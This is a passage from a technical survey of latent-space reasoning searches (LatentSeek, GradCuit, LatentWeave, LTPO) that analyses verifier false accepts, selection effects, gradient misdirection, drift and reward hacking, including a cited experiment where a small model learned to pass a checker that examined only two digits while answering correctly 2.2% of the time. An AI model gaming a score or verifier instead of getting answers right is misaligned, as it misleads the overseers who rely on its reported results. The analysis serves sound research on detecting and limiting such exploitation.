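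LTPO has no pass mark, so it has no false-accept rate. A suitable test would measure how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong answer to the same question. The paper reports accuracy after the search but not this comparison.

### Weighted checks and their audit

LatentWeave asks its verifier four things about each solution: whether the reasoning is consistent, whether the final answer is correct, whether the answer is complete and whether the solution understood the question. The verifier also considers the image. If *w_k* is the weight of check *k*, the reward is

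*R* = −(sum of *w_k* over the failed checks) / (sum of all *w_k*).

The weights are 0.30 for consistency, 0.40 for correctness and 0.15 each for completeness and understanding. Correctness therefore counts for much more than it does in LatentSeek, but the other checks can still outweigh it, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. A solution that reasons soundly but selects the wrong option in its last line fails only the correctness check and scores −0.40. That is higher than the −0.45 given to a solution that selects the right option but fails two checks because it contains a flawed step and omits the required final line.

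Meng and colleagues audited each check on 400 items, with separately established judgements as the standard.

| Check | Agreement (95% interval) | AUROC | Calibration error | Correlation with length | Same-family gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| Final-answer correctness | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Completeness | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
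| Question understanding | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 3.6 |

Agreement is the share of items on which the verifier matched the standard. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The calibration error is the average gap between the verifier's confidence and how often it is right. The last two columns measure bias. One gives the rank correlation between the score and the length of the output, and the other gives the extra credit the verifier gives to outputs from its own model family. The paper doesn't state the unit of that credit.

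The correctness check does best on every measure. The other three together carry 60% of the weight, yet each gives the higher score to the wrong answer in 25% to 30% of pairs, counting ties as half. They also reward length more than the correctness check does, especially the completeness check. A search that optimises the total score could therefore raise it somewhat by producing longer solutions, whether or not the answer improves.

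The audit doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects. For a plain True-or-False verdict, AUROC equals one minus the average of the two error rates. An AUROC of 0.89 would then mean that the two rates add up to 0.22, so the false-accept rate could be at most 22%. But the audit appears to have used graded scores, given its calibration figures, in which case the false-accept rate depends on the pass mark. LatentWeave has no pass mark. It completes a fixed number of updates and uses the score to compare sampled solutions, so AUROC is more relevant to it than the false-accept rate.

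It is also unclear which model's judgement the audit measures, because Meng and colleagues never name the verifier model, and their table reporting memory use refers only to "external" rewards. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the answering model, Best-of-N with the verifier used at most 21 GB of GPU memory. Voting among sampled answers, which needs no verifier, also used 21 GB. The verifier therefore seems to have taken up no extra memory on that GPU. It may have been the answering model under another prompt, or a different model running elsewhere. Until the verifier is identified, the audit can't count as a measurement of a model judging its own answers.

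### A classifier that reads hidden states

Huginn-3.5B is a language model that does part of its reasoning in its hidden states, without producing text. It starts from random noise and applies the same block of layers 32 times by default, then turns the last hidden states into text. The states after each repetition form a path, and different random starting points give different paths and sometimes different answers.

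Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, asked whether these paths predict if the answer will be right. They plotted 100 paths each for problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Paths that led to right answers tended to converge, while those that led to wrong answers were more scattered. They then trained a small classifier on five paths per training question, labelling each path by whether its answer was correct. On new questions, its AUROC was close to 1.0 for SVAMP (school-level arithmetic problems) and about 0.8 for MBPP (short Python programming tasks). The classifier improved as it received more of the 32 steps, then levelled off.

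Such a classifier doesn't take the text as input, so fluent prose can't affect its scores. It may also detect signs of confusion that don't show in the written solution. But it needs labelled answers, which the other methods were designed to avoid, and it learns which states tend to accompany right answers, not why they are right. An AUROC of 0.8 on MBPP means that a wrong program scores higher than a right one in about a fifth of random pairs.

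The figures may also overstate how useful the classifier would be in a search, because an AUROC for a whole test set compares answers to different questions. If the model always solved the easy half of a set and always failed the hard half, a classifier that detected only difficulty would score a perfect 1.0. But it couldn't rank two answers to the same question, which is all that a search on one question needs. The plots suggest differences within single questions too, but they show selected problems and don't measure the size of the effect. The same reservation applies to the AUROC figures in LatentWeave's audit.

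Du and colleagues use the classifier to favour promising paths among those the model samples, which keeps the candidates similar to the paths they trained it on. Since the classifier is a smooth function of the hidden states, a latent search could instead follow its gradient, but it could soon reach states unlike any in the training data. High accuracy on sampled paths is no evidence that the classifier would remain accurate on those states. Du and colleagues also apply the method to ordinary language models, treating the hidden states in successive layers as the steps of a path, and report that the classifier transfers between subject areas.

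### Changing the verifier

When Li and colleagues replaced LatentSeek's self-reward with an oracle reward, its average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500. No real verifier will close the whole gap, but better scoring could clearly raise accuracy.

One option is to let the verifier see only the question and the final answer, as GradCuit does, so that the search can't gain a pass by rewording a bad argument. Yu and colleagues don't test this choice separately. The closest comparison is between their run of LatentSeek, which used the answer-only verifier, and the original LatentSeek study, which used the four checks. Three models appear in both papers with boxed answers on MATH-500. LatentSeek raised their accuracy by an average of 4.2 points with the four checks and 2.9 points with the answer-only verifier. The two studies also differ in other ways,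 including how long a solution could be, and a difference this small could easily be chance on 500 questions. The comparison gives no evidence that hiding the solution improves accuracy, and the false accepts on GPQA-Diamond show that hiding it isn't enough to make a verdict reliable.

Combining several checks helps to the extent that they fail on different answers. If a wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing each of two checks and the chances are independent, only 4% of wrong answers pass both. If both checks pass the same wrong answers, the rate stays at 20%. Checks made by prompting a single model are likely to miss many of the same errors. Requiring an answer to pass every check also rejects more correct answers. A weighted sum avoids this, but it lets a wrong answer make up for failing a correctness check by being well presented.

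Meng and colleagues removed the checks one at a time with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and accuracy fell each time. Without the correctness check, it fell by 1.81 points on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with images, and by 1.87 on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Removing the consistency check lowered accuracy by about one point on each set, and removing either of the other two lowered it by between 0.37 and 0.61. The full method had gained 6.46 and 5.14 points over ordinary answering, so most of the gain remained without the correctness check, the only one that judges the final answer directly. Some of the gain comes from hints that a separately trained model adds to the question rather than from the checks.

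Changing the weights also had a small effect. On MathVista, another visual mathematics benchmark, raising the weight of correctness from 0.40 to 0.70 lowered accuracy by 0.70 points. Reducing that weight to 0.15 and favouring consistency and completeness lowered accuracy by 1.50 points. These differences amount to seven and fifteen answers out of 1,000. They are too small to support a precise choice of weights, but they suggest that the score shouldn't consist mainly of checks on form.

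Another remedy is to use a different model as the verifier, since it may not share the first model's errors. Lu and colleagues found that models accept wrong answers more readily from their own family, and LatentWeave's audit shows extra credit for same-family outputs in all four checks. But the verifier must also be good at judging answers. When Li and colleagues used a separate reward model trained for mathematics, LatentSeek averaged 64.8% on GSM8K, against 77.2% with the self-reward and 61.6% with no search. For two of the five models, the search with the outside verifier did worse than no search.

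That result concerns one reward model on one benchmark. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward model's scores were inaccurate or just less well suited to the loop's threshold. A larger general-purpose model might do better, but every update would take more compute, and the method would lose the convenience of a single frozen model. The larger model's errors would still need measuring, since an independent verifier can also have a high false-accept rate.

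### Auditing for false accepts before the search

This kind of audit needs questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the system will face. The frozen model answers them, a program separates the right answers from the wrong, and the verifier judges both groups. Developers should calculate the false-accept rate separately for easy and hard questions, because an average over both can hide failures on the hard ones, where verification matters most.

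The precision of a measured false-accept rate depends on the number of wrong answers. If a model gets 80% of 400 questions right, only the 80 wrong answers can be used to estimate the rate. If the verifier accepts eight of them, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 19%. If it accepts none, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. This uncertainty matters more for a search than for a single check, because the verifier may score several answers to the same question.

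The wrong answers should also come from the search itself, since altered hidden states can produce text that ordinary sampling rarely does. GradCuit's updates don't depend on the verifier's verdicts, except that a verdict of True stops the search. Developers can therefore switch off the stopping rule, run each labelled question through all ten updates and save the eleven answers. They can then apply any verifier to the saved answers to find exactly where the search would have stopped and whether it would have returned a right answer. A single set of runs is enough to compare an answer-only prompt, a combination of checks and an outside model on the same answers.

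LatentSeek can't be replayed this exactly, because the sizes of its scores affect later updates. The control experiment with a constant reward of −1 would still supply many answers from altered states, and developers could test a new verifier on those answers before using it in the loop. In LatentWeave, the scores also determine the direction of the updates, so each new verifier leads the search to different texts, and the audit has to rerun the search for every verifier.

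## Why raising the score can produce wrong answers

A search can end in a wrong answer that the verifier accepts even when every part of the method works as designed. This can happen through selection, direction or drift. Selection occurs when repeated attempts to find an answer that passes give wrong answers more chances to pass. It requires only repetition and an imperfect verifier, so it affects Best-of-N as well as latent optimisation. Direction is a problem because updates can raise the score while making a right answer less likely. Drift occurs when the search reaches hidden states or texts for which the verifier's usual error rate no longer holds.

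### Stopping at the first accepted answer

The hypothetical verifier described earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, on questions so hard that each independent attempt has only a 10% chance of being right. A single attempt is right and accepted 9% of the time (0.10 × 0.90), wrong and accepted 18% of the time (0.90 × 0.20), and rejected the other 73%.

LatentSeek and GradCuit allow ten updates after the first answer, which makes eleven attempts. The probability that the verifier rejects all eleven is 0.73^11, or about 3%, so it accepts an answer to about 97% of questions. As before, two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong, whichever attempt produced them.

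| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 40.7% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 52.8% | 20.7% |
| 11 | 32.3% | 64.6% | 3.1% |
| Unlimited | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

This search raises the model's accuracy from 10% to 32%, but it also raises the acceptance rate from 27% to 97%, and most of the additional accepted answers are wrong. The verifier is no worse on the eleventh attempt than on the first, but the loop gives it more wrong answers to check and keeps the first one it accepts.

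Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the share of right answers that pass, and *f* the false-accept rate. An attempt passes with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and the chance of ending with an accepted right answer after *N* attempts is

*S_N* = (τ*p*/*s*) (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The chance of returning a right answer after *N* attempts is the verifier's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. The chance of a pass approaches one as *N* grows, but precision doesn't depend on *N*, so more attempts can bring accuracy close to the verifier's precision but not above it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that accepting wrong answers limits the accuracy of resampling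 in this way, however much computation is available.

### When repeated attempts help

LatentSeek and GradCuit return the last attempt if nothing passes, and that attempt is occasionally right. Adding this case to the formula, and writing *C* for the ceiling τ*p*/*s*, gives the accuracy of the whole loop as

*A_N* = *C* − (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) (*C* − *p*).

With one attempt this equals *p*, as it should. Every further attempt closes a fixed fraction *s* of the remaining gap between the accuracy and *C*. The search therefore improves on a single attempt if *C* is above *p*, and does worse if *C* is below it. Since *C* = τ*p*/*s*, the condition *C* > *p* is the same as τ > *s*. And *s* is a weighted average of τ and *f*, so τ exceeds it exactly when

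τ > *f*.

Unlimited independent attempts give higher accuracy than a single attempt exactly when right answers pass the verifier more often than wrong ones. Under this return rule, the same holds for any number of attempts above one. The gain from unlimited attempts is *p*(1 − *p*)(τ − *f*)/*s*, or 23.3 percentage points in the example.

Lu and colleagues call the same quantity, precision minus the solver's accuracy, "verifier gain". They compared it with the results of actual resampling for all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts and keeping the last one if none passed. The prediction became more accurate as the number of attempts rose from three to ten, as expected for a limit that the search approaches gradually. Models that verified their own answers had the smallest gains.

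The condition is easy to meet. A verifier that passes 51% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones meets it, yet most of the answers it accepts can still be wrong. For most accepted answers to be right, τ*p* has to exceed *f*(1 − *p*), which is much harder when right answers are rare. In the example, the false-accept rate would have to fall below 10%. If it stayed at 20%, the model would have to be right on more than 18% of attempts.

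### Correlated attempts and shared blind spots

Some questions are much harder for the model than others, so an attempt at a given question may be far more or less likely to succeed than the model's average accuracy suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves 27% of competition-style problems per attempt on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

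The results change a great deal if the example's 10% accuracy is an average over easy and impossible questions. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on one question in eight and never right on the rest, with the same verifier. A single attempt still gives an accepted right answer on 9% of questions and an accepted wrong one on 18%. After eleven attempts, only 11.8% of questions have an accepted right answer and 80.6% have an accepted wrong one. Most of the solvable questions get an accepted answer on the first attempt, so only about 4% of the questions still open after it are solvable. Answers accepted later are therefore less likely to be right, even though the verifier's error rates stay the same. Just 13% of those accepted on the second attempt are right, compared with 33% on the first.

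The condition τ > *f* also has to hold within a question, and averages over a benchmark can hide that it doesn't. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 10% right. The verifier passes 90% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, whether right or wrong. It can't distinguish right from wrong on any single question, so accuracy stays at 50% however long the search runs, even though the verifier passes 83% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones across the whole set. Real verifiers show a milder form of this problem. On a set of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar found that tasks the system solved more often also received higher scores on average. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one was 0.79 across tasks but 0.75 within a task.

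*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the verifier's false-accept rate as a property of each question, with its own distribution over the generator's wrong answers. The upper end of that distribution contains the errors that the generator tends to make and the verifier tends to miss. A verifier can do very well on random errors and still miss many of its own generator's errors, so testing it on planted errors or another model's errors may not reveal this weakness.

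*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this overlap in visual questions, having tested six open models on medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, so a search would help only if they accepted more than 71% of their right ones. In a separate comparison, each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

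Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again doesn't reliably help. In 79% of known errors, the new solution repeated the old error or was compatible with it. Jin and colleagues also ran a five-turn loop that gave the model the verdict as written feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and at most 6% were corrected. Medical images are an unfavourable case, with false-accept rates 22 to 34 points higher than on general visual questions. The loop also revised text rather than hidden states.

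Asking the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict helps only when its errors vary from one call to the next. In the first example, three independent calls would raise the share of right answers that pass to 97.2%, lower the false-accept rate to 10.4%, and raise the ceiling from 33% to 51%. If one wrong answer in five always passes and the others never do, the false-accept rate stays at 20% and the ceiling reaches only 35%. Voting can also lower the ceiling. If a quarter of wrong answers each have an 80% chance of passing and the rest have none, the false-accept rate is still 20% with one call, but three calls raise it to 22.4% and the ceiling falls slightly, to 32.5%. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true ones. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of wrong answers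 passed at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA. GradCuit's verifier is greedy, so it would repeat its first verdict on every call.

Latent optimisation also makes each attempt depend on earlier ones, because an update is designed to make a rejected text less likely. If an ideal update removed every answer the verifier rejects and left the proportions among the others unchanged, the next answer in the first example would certainly pass but would have a one-in-three chance of being right. The search would reach the old ceiling in one step but could not exceed it. To do better, an update has to make right answers more likely relative to the wrong answers that pass.

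### When a higher score points the wrong way

*Thinking on the Fly* analyses the direction of the updates in two theorems. They treat the search as movement over two landscapes. At each setting *H* of LTPO's adjustable vectors, *J*_conf(*H*) is the average confidence of the random probes around it, and *J*_corr(*H*) is the chance that such a probe leads to a right answer. The update follows the gradient of *J*_conf. For a small step size η, the change in correctness is approximately

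Δ*J*_corr ≈ η ∇*J*_conf · ∇*J*_corr.

The first theorem is that the step improves correctness if and only if this dot product is positive, meaning the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. Suppose there are only two adjustable numbers, with a confidence gradient of (3, 1) and a correctness gradient of (−0.1, 0.2). The dot product is −0.1. With η = 0.1, the step raises confidence by about 1 and lowers the chance of a right answer by about one percentage point. The theorem applies to very small steps, because both gradients can change over a longer one. If the dot product is zero, the approximation can't determine whether the step improves correctness.

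The score can become misleading even if the gradients of confidence and correctness don't oppose each other. In a search space as large as LTPO's, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles. If confidence were unrelated to correctness near the starting point, following the confidence gradient would raise the score quickly but leave the chance of a right answer almost unchanged, which counts as reward hacking in the broad sense.

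Whether raising confidence improves accuracy depends on the slope of *J*_corr at the current states for the current question, even if confident answers are right more often on average. The search can't observe this slope while answering, as *Thinking on the Fly* acknowledges, because computing it requires knowing which answers are right. On questions with known answers, researchers could estimate the dot product by moving the vectors a short way along the confidence gradient and checking whether accuracy rises.

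The second theorem describes where a long search ends. It assumes a "trap", a strict local peak of confidence where the chance of a right answer is below some small number ε. If a search starts in the trap's basin of attraction, the set of points from which following the confidence gradient leads to that peak, it converges to the trap and its chance of being right ends below ε. In the proof, confidence rises along the path at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so the gap between the current confidence and the peak confidence keeps shrinking. Correctness does not affect the path, so a low chance of being right does not move the search away from the trap.

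The theorem's assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that traps exist in a real model, how many there are or how much of the space their basins cover. A confident right answer would attract a search in the same way. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and a continuous path. The paper extends it to noisy updates in two cases. The first relies on a classical result that requires step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate over an unlimited number of updates. The second uses a small constant step with limited noise, and brings the search only near the peak. LTPO's published searches are far too short for either case to apply.

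If LTPO keeps its highest-scoring probe, the theory of selection by a graded score applies. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of such a selection approaches the share of right answers among the very highest scores. If that share is 30%, accuracy tends towards 30%, even when 70% of the candidates with middling scores are right. In one example from *Thinking on the Fly*, the problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The right answer, 2220, had a lower confidence score than the wrong answer, 120. Checking the digits would have ruled out 120, which contains a 1, but LTPO's score doesn't take them into account.

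### The starting mix of right answers and exploits

The same conflict can arise with True-or-False verdicts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model's weights on rewards from automated checks. Their results concern training, not a search with a frozen model, but the central equation applies to any process that changes how often each answer appears. Let *P* be the probability that an answer passes and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong, which they call the hacked share. The probability of a right answer is *P*(1 − *q*), provided that the verifier passes every right answer. Its rate of change is

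(1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *P*) − *P* × (rate of change of *q*).

The first term is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss from a larger share of passing answers being wrong. If the pass rate *P* rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while that share, *q*, rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward rises but the probability of a right answer falls from 0.42 to 0.385. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls exactly when the loss exceeds the gain at some point during training.

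Whether the hacked share grows depends on its current size and on how the model's parameters link the groups of answers. Wrong answers that pass the verifier (exploits) contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so the gradient favours them more strongly when that share is larger. A change that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones may raise the probability of exploits even more, or it may limit it. In the simplest case, with one right answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score, whichever passing answer starts out more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other.

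Moya and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small simulated decision task by varying the share of passing answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell throughout the recorded period, although the reward kept rising.

They also trained a language model of 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Right answers and exploits were equally common in the examples used to prepare the model. After 20 rounds of training, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were right. The task made exploitation unusually easy, so these figures show that this can happen but not that it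 is typical.

The algebra also applies to LatentSeek and GradCuit when they push away from rejected text. If the rejected texts are random samples, the average push points exactly in the direction that most quickly raises the total probability of passing. That total includes both right answers and wrong answers that pass, and the update favours neither. Each update uses a single text, so it follows this direction only very roughly.

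An important part of the training result doesn't carry over to LatentSeek and GradCuit. In training, a wrong answer that passes the verifier earns a reward, becomes more likely and earns more rewards later. These two methods stop at the first accepted answer, so they never reinforce it. The initial hacked share still matters because it is one minus the precision, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve. That share was two-thirds in the example with eleven attempts, and independent sampling doesn't change it. LatentWeave is closer to training because it keeps moving towards its best-scoring texts.

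The verifier's record isn't enough to determine which of these outcomes has occurred. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. Training produces the same record in both cases, so a monitor with only that record can't distinguish them. The same argument applies to a log of hidden states, texts and verdicts from a latent search. It rules out a guarantee based on the verdicts alone, but a monitor with additional knowledge, such as which digits an answer may contain, can still succeed. In the digit task, adding a correction based on whether accepted answers were actually right brought accuracy to 97.2%, and checking only a quarter of those answers still gave 95.2%. This correction isn't available to a search on a new question, which has no such labels.

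### Drift away from familiar states and texts

So far the false-accept rate for a given question has been a fixed number, but it depends on which wrong answers the model produces. Write *V*(*x*) = 1 if the verifier passes text *x* and 0 if it doesn't. With hidden states *z*, the false-accept rate is

*f*(*z*) = Σ π(*x* | *z*, *c*) *V*(*x*) / Σ π(*x* | *z*, *c*),

where both sums run over wrong answers only. Changing *z* changes the weights in this average, so the rate can rise although the verifier is exactly the same. If it rose from 20% to 50% in the example with eleven attempts, the ceiling would fall from 33% to 17%. At 90% it would equal the rate for right answers, and the search would be no better than a single attempt.

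Li and colleagues warn that the reward can become unreliable if the search changes the hidden states too much. LatentSeek's verifier scores the whole solution, including any garbled passages. GradCuit's verifier receives only the answer, but the altered states can still change which wrong answers reach it.

A verifier's error rate can change even when the text it checks looks normal. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept one verifier, GPT-4o mini, and varied the model that answered GSM8K questions. The verifier's blind spot, a measure of how often it accepts wrong answers, rose from 0.12 when the answering model had 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 when it had 14 billion. The paper attributes this to the subtler errors of stronger models. A latent search doesn't make the model stronger, but it discards the errors that the verifier catches, and those that remain may be harder to detect.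 The verifier's error rate on first answers therefore may not hold for later ones.

The published accuracy of LatentSeek's self-reward can't be used to tell whether raising the score produces wrong answers, because it combines first answers, which come from unaltered hidden states, with later ones, which come from altered states. In the format used for that measurement, the search made only 0.14 updates per question for Qwen2.5 14B, so about 88% of the solutions came from unaltered states. For Qwen2.5 1.5B it made 4.59 updates per question, and about 82% of the solutions came from altered states. The 1.5B model's verdicts were also the least accurate of the five models', but this could be due to drift or to its being the weakest model.

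A score computed directly from altered states is more exposed to reward hacking. LTPO, for example, computes its confidence from input vectors that match no token in the vocabulary. The clearest examples of reward hacking so far come from image and video generation. In *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), a method that adjusts a single image by following a reward model's gradient adds unnatural noise to fine textures as the number of steps grows towards 30. The paper attributes this noise to such reward models being overly sensitive to fine detail.

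*CoRe* (2026) reports a similar failure in a video generator trained against a frozen reward model that reads the generator's internal representations. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100, while the reward rose rapidly. With an added training term that tied the generator to real videos, the reward still rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of movement fell from 68 to 28. By step 500, the reward model scored generated material above real material. Both papers describe systems that follow the reward's own gradient, which LatentSeek and GradCuit don't do, so the papers' results show how drift works but not how common it is in language models.

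Drift and selection can be hard to tell apart in a benchmark because both can lower the share of accepted answers that are right with each update. Under selection, the share falls because the easy questions have already left the loop. To isolate drift, researchers can take questions with known answers and collect wrong answers to each from ordinary sampling and from the altered states. If the same verifier accepts a larger share of the wrong answers from the altered states than from ordinary sampling on the same question, the search has moved to answers on which the verifier is less reliable.

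## What experiments show about exploited scores

The clearest published case of a score that favours a wrong answer is LTPO's problem about multiples of 30, where the wrong answer, 120, scored 6.375 and the right one, 2220, scored 4.781. *Thinking on the Fly* prints both solutions in full. Their first two steps are identical, and both reach 222, the smallest positive number with only the digits 0 and 2 that is divisible by 3. The right solution then finds a multiple of 222 that ends in zero. The wrong one doubles 222 to 444, wrongly states that 444 isn't a multiple of 3, starts again from the multiples of 30 and settles on 120, with the false claim that it "has only the digits 0 and 2".

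LTPO computes its score before the model writes anything, so none of these mistakes could lower it. The paper describes the search as converging on the wrong answer, but doesn't give the answer or the score from before the search. The pair therefore shows that the score can rank two answers in the wrong order, which reward hacking requires, but not that a search raised the score step by step without improving the answer. The paper doesn't report how often such pairs occur.

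### Whether higher confidence raised accuracy

Across four models and five benchmarks, LTPO raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 points over the same prompt with its placeholder tokens left unoptimised. This is the best comparison because only the search differs. About three-quarters of the gain comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. Over eight runs on those two sets, LTPO solved 14 more problems out of 240. On the three larger benchmarks, the average gain was 1.2 points.

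Those results come from settings tuned for each model and benchmark. The paper also tests LLaMA 3.1 8B with one fixed setting. That comparison leaves out unoptimised placeholders, which the table adds.

| LLaMA 3.1 8B, accuracy in % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ASDiv-Aug | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised placeholders | 80.67 | 46.20 | 89.50 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| LTPO, tuned settings | 81.27 | 49.00 | 89.69 | 16.67 | 6.67 |
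| LTPO, one fixed setting | 80.29 | 45.80 | 88.05 | 13.33 | 6.67 |

With the fixed setting, the search did slightly worse than no search on all three larger benchmarks and solved one more problem on each AIME set. These differences are small, and the runs may have used different numbers of placeholders. Still, there is no evidence here that searching for higher confidence improved accuracy on the larger benchmarks.

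LTPO's gains over ordinary step-by-step prompting are larger, but they include the effect of a different prompt. On ASDiv-Aug, the new prompt alone raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's score from 79.58% to 89.50%. The largest gain outside mathematics, from 64.4% to 76.4% on questions about dates with Qwen2.5 7B, was measured only against the ordinary prompt, so some or all of it could come from the new wording.

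### What the gap to an oracle contains

Li and colleagues ran LatentSeek both with its self-reward and with an oracle reward. The table gives averages over five models and two answer formats, with ordinary step-by-step prompting as the baseline.

| Accuracy in % | No search | Self-reward | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 53.3 | 57.8 | 75.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 13.0 |

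The self-reward achieved 56% of the oracle's gain on GSM8K but only 20% on MATH-500. False rejects contribute to the shortfall as well as false accepts, so exploited scores don't explain all of it. The oracle also ends the search as soon as any of up to eleven answers is right, so its accuracy measures how often the search finds a right answer at all.

The accuracy gap between the oracle and self-reward searches is only a loose measure of false accepts. On MATH-500, LatentSeek averaged 1.41 updates per question over both formats, so at most 14.1% of searches ran out of updates. Since 57.8% of final answers were right, at least 28.1% of questions ended with a wrong answer that the verifier had passed. That exceeds the 17.7-point gap, so many of these false accepts probably did not lower accuracy, because the oracle search failed on the same questions. On at least 17.7% of all questions, the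 oracle search was right and the self-reward search was wrong. Running out of updates explains at most 14.1 points of that, so on at least 3.6% of questions the self-reward search stopped at a wrong answer while the oracle search found the right one.

Li and colleagues tested only a complete oracle, which could overrule both mistaken passes and mistaken rejections. Testing a separate oracle for each kind of error would separate their effects.

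When an oracle checks the answers, each extra attempt gives a model another chance to be right by luck. With an oracle and up to 256 updates, Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 82.8% on MATH-500 and 23.3% on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues compare this with 74.6% and 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that had no oracle. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 257 attempts on about 23% of problems. The small model was probably not guessing, but its AIME score isn't enough to show that.

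### What remains without an informative reward

In the control described earlier, which fixed the reward at −1, every search made all ten updates. LatentSeek's accuracy on GSM8K was 62.97% in this control, 77.18% with the self-reward and 61.56% without search. It therefore gained only 1.4 points over no search, compared with 15.6 with the self-reward. These runs used JSON, a structured text format, for the answers.

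The control also shows how ten updates affect accuracy when nothing stops them. The average accuracy of four of the five models fell from 73.1% to 71.3%. The fifth, Qwen2.5 1.5B, rose from 15.3% to 29.5%. Formatting had probably held it back, because it scored 68.1% when it had to put the answer in a box instead. Moving away from a badly formatted answer can fix the format without any information from a verifier.

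Ten updates therefore did little damage to the other four models' average accuracy, although corrected answers could have partly offset answers that became wrong. With the self-reward, the same four models reached 85.4%. Since the size of the score hardly affects the direction of LatentSeek's updates, most of that benefit probably comes from stopping the updates at a good moment.

In another control, Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states once and let the model answer. LatentSeek's accuracy was 13.66 points higher on average, which they attribute to gradient guidance. But the noisy version had one attempt, while LatentSeek had up to eleven and used a verifier to decide when to stop.

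Best-of-N is a fairer comparison because, like LatentSeek, it uses repeated attempts and a verifier. With ten samples scored by the same self-reward, the four larger models averaged 81.5% on GSM8K in the JSON format. Selecting among ordinary samples produced about two-thirds of LatentSeek's gain over no search. LatentSeek still scored 3.9 points higher with fewer attempts on average, so changing the hidden states seems to have helped as well.

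GradCuit has more informative controls. Yu and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and averaged the results over five models and three benchmarks, with boxed answers.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 60.5% |
| Added sentence, hidden states unchanged | 62.0% |
| Added sentence, hidden states moved in random directions | 64.2% |
| Full GradCuit | 66.6% |

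The random version keeps about 60% of the full method's gain over ordinary prompting. Yu and colleagues describe it as a walk without reward guidance, but according to their implementation notes, it still uses the verifier to decide when to stop. The model's verdict therefore determines which answer the random version returns. The third row adds both random movement and selection by the verifier to the second, and no control separates their effects.

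The last step adds the gradient's direction and gains 2.4 points. The random moves were also far shorter than the gradient moves, so some of that gain may come from distance. After a very short move, greedy decoding can produce the same text, which wastes an attempt. A control using random moves as long as the gradient moves would show how much the direction contributes.

The table's second row gives GradCuit's starting accuracy, because its first answer comes from the added sentence with unchanged hidden states. The search raised accuracy above that level in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.6 points on average. LatentSeek matched or improved on ordinary prompting in every setting of its original study. Neither set of averages shows reward hacking in the strict sense of Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires accuracy to fall below its starting level. The many wrong answers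 that the verifier passed are still failures under the broader definition used here.

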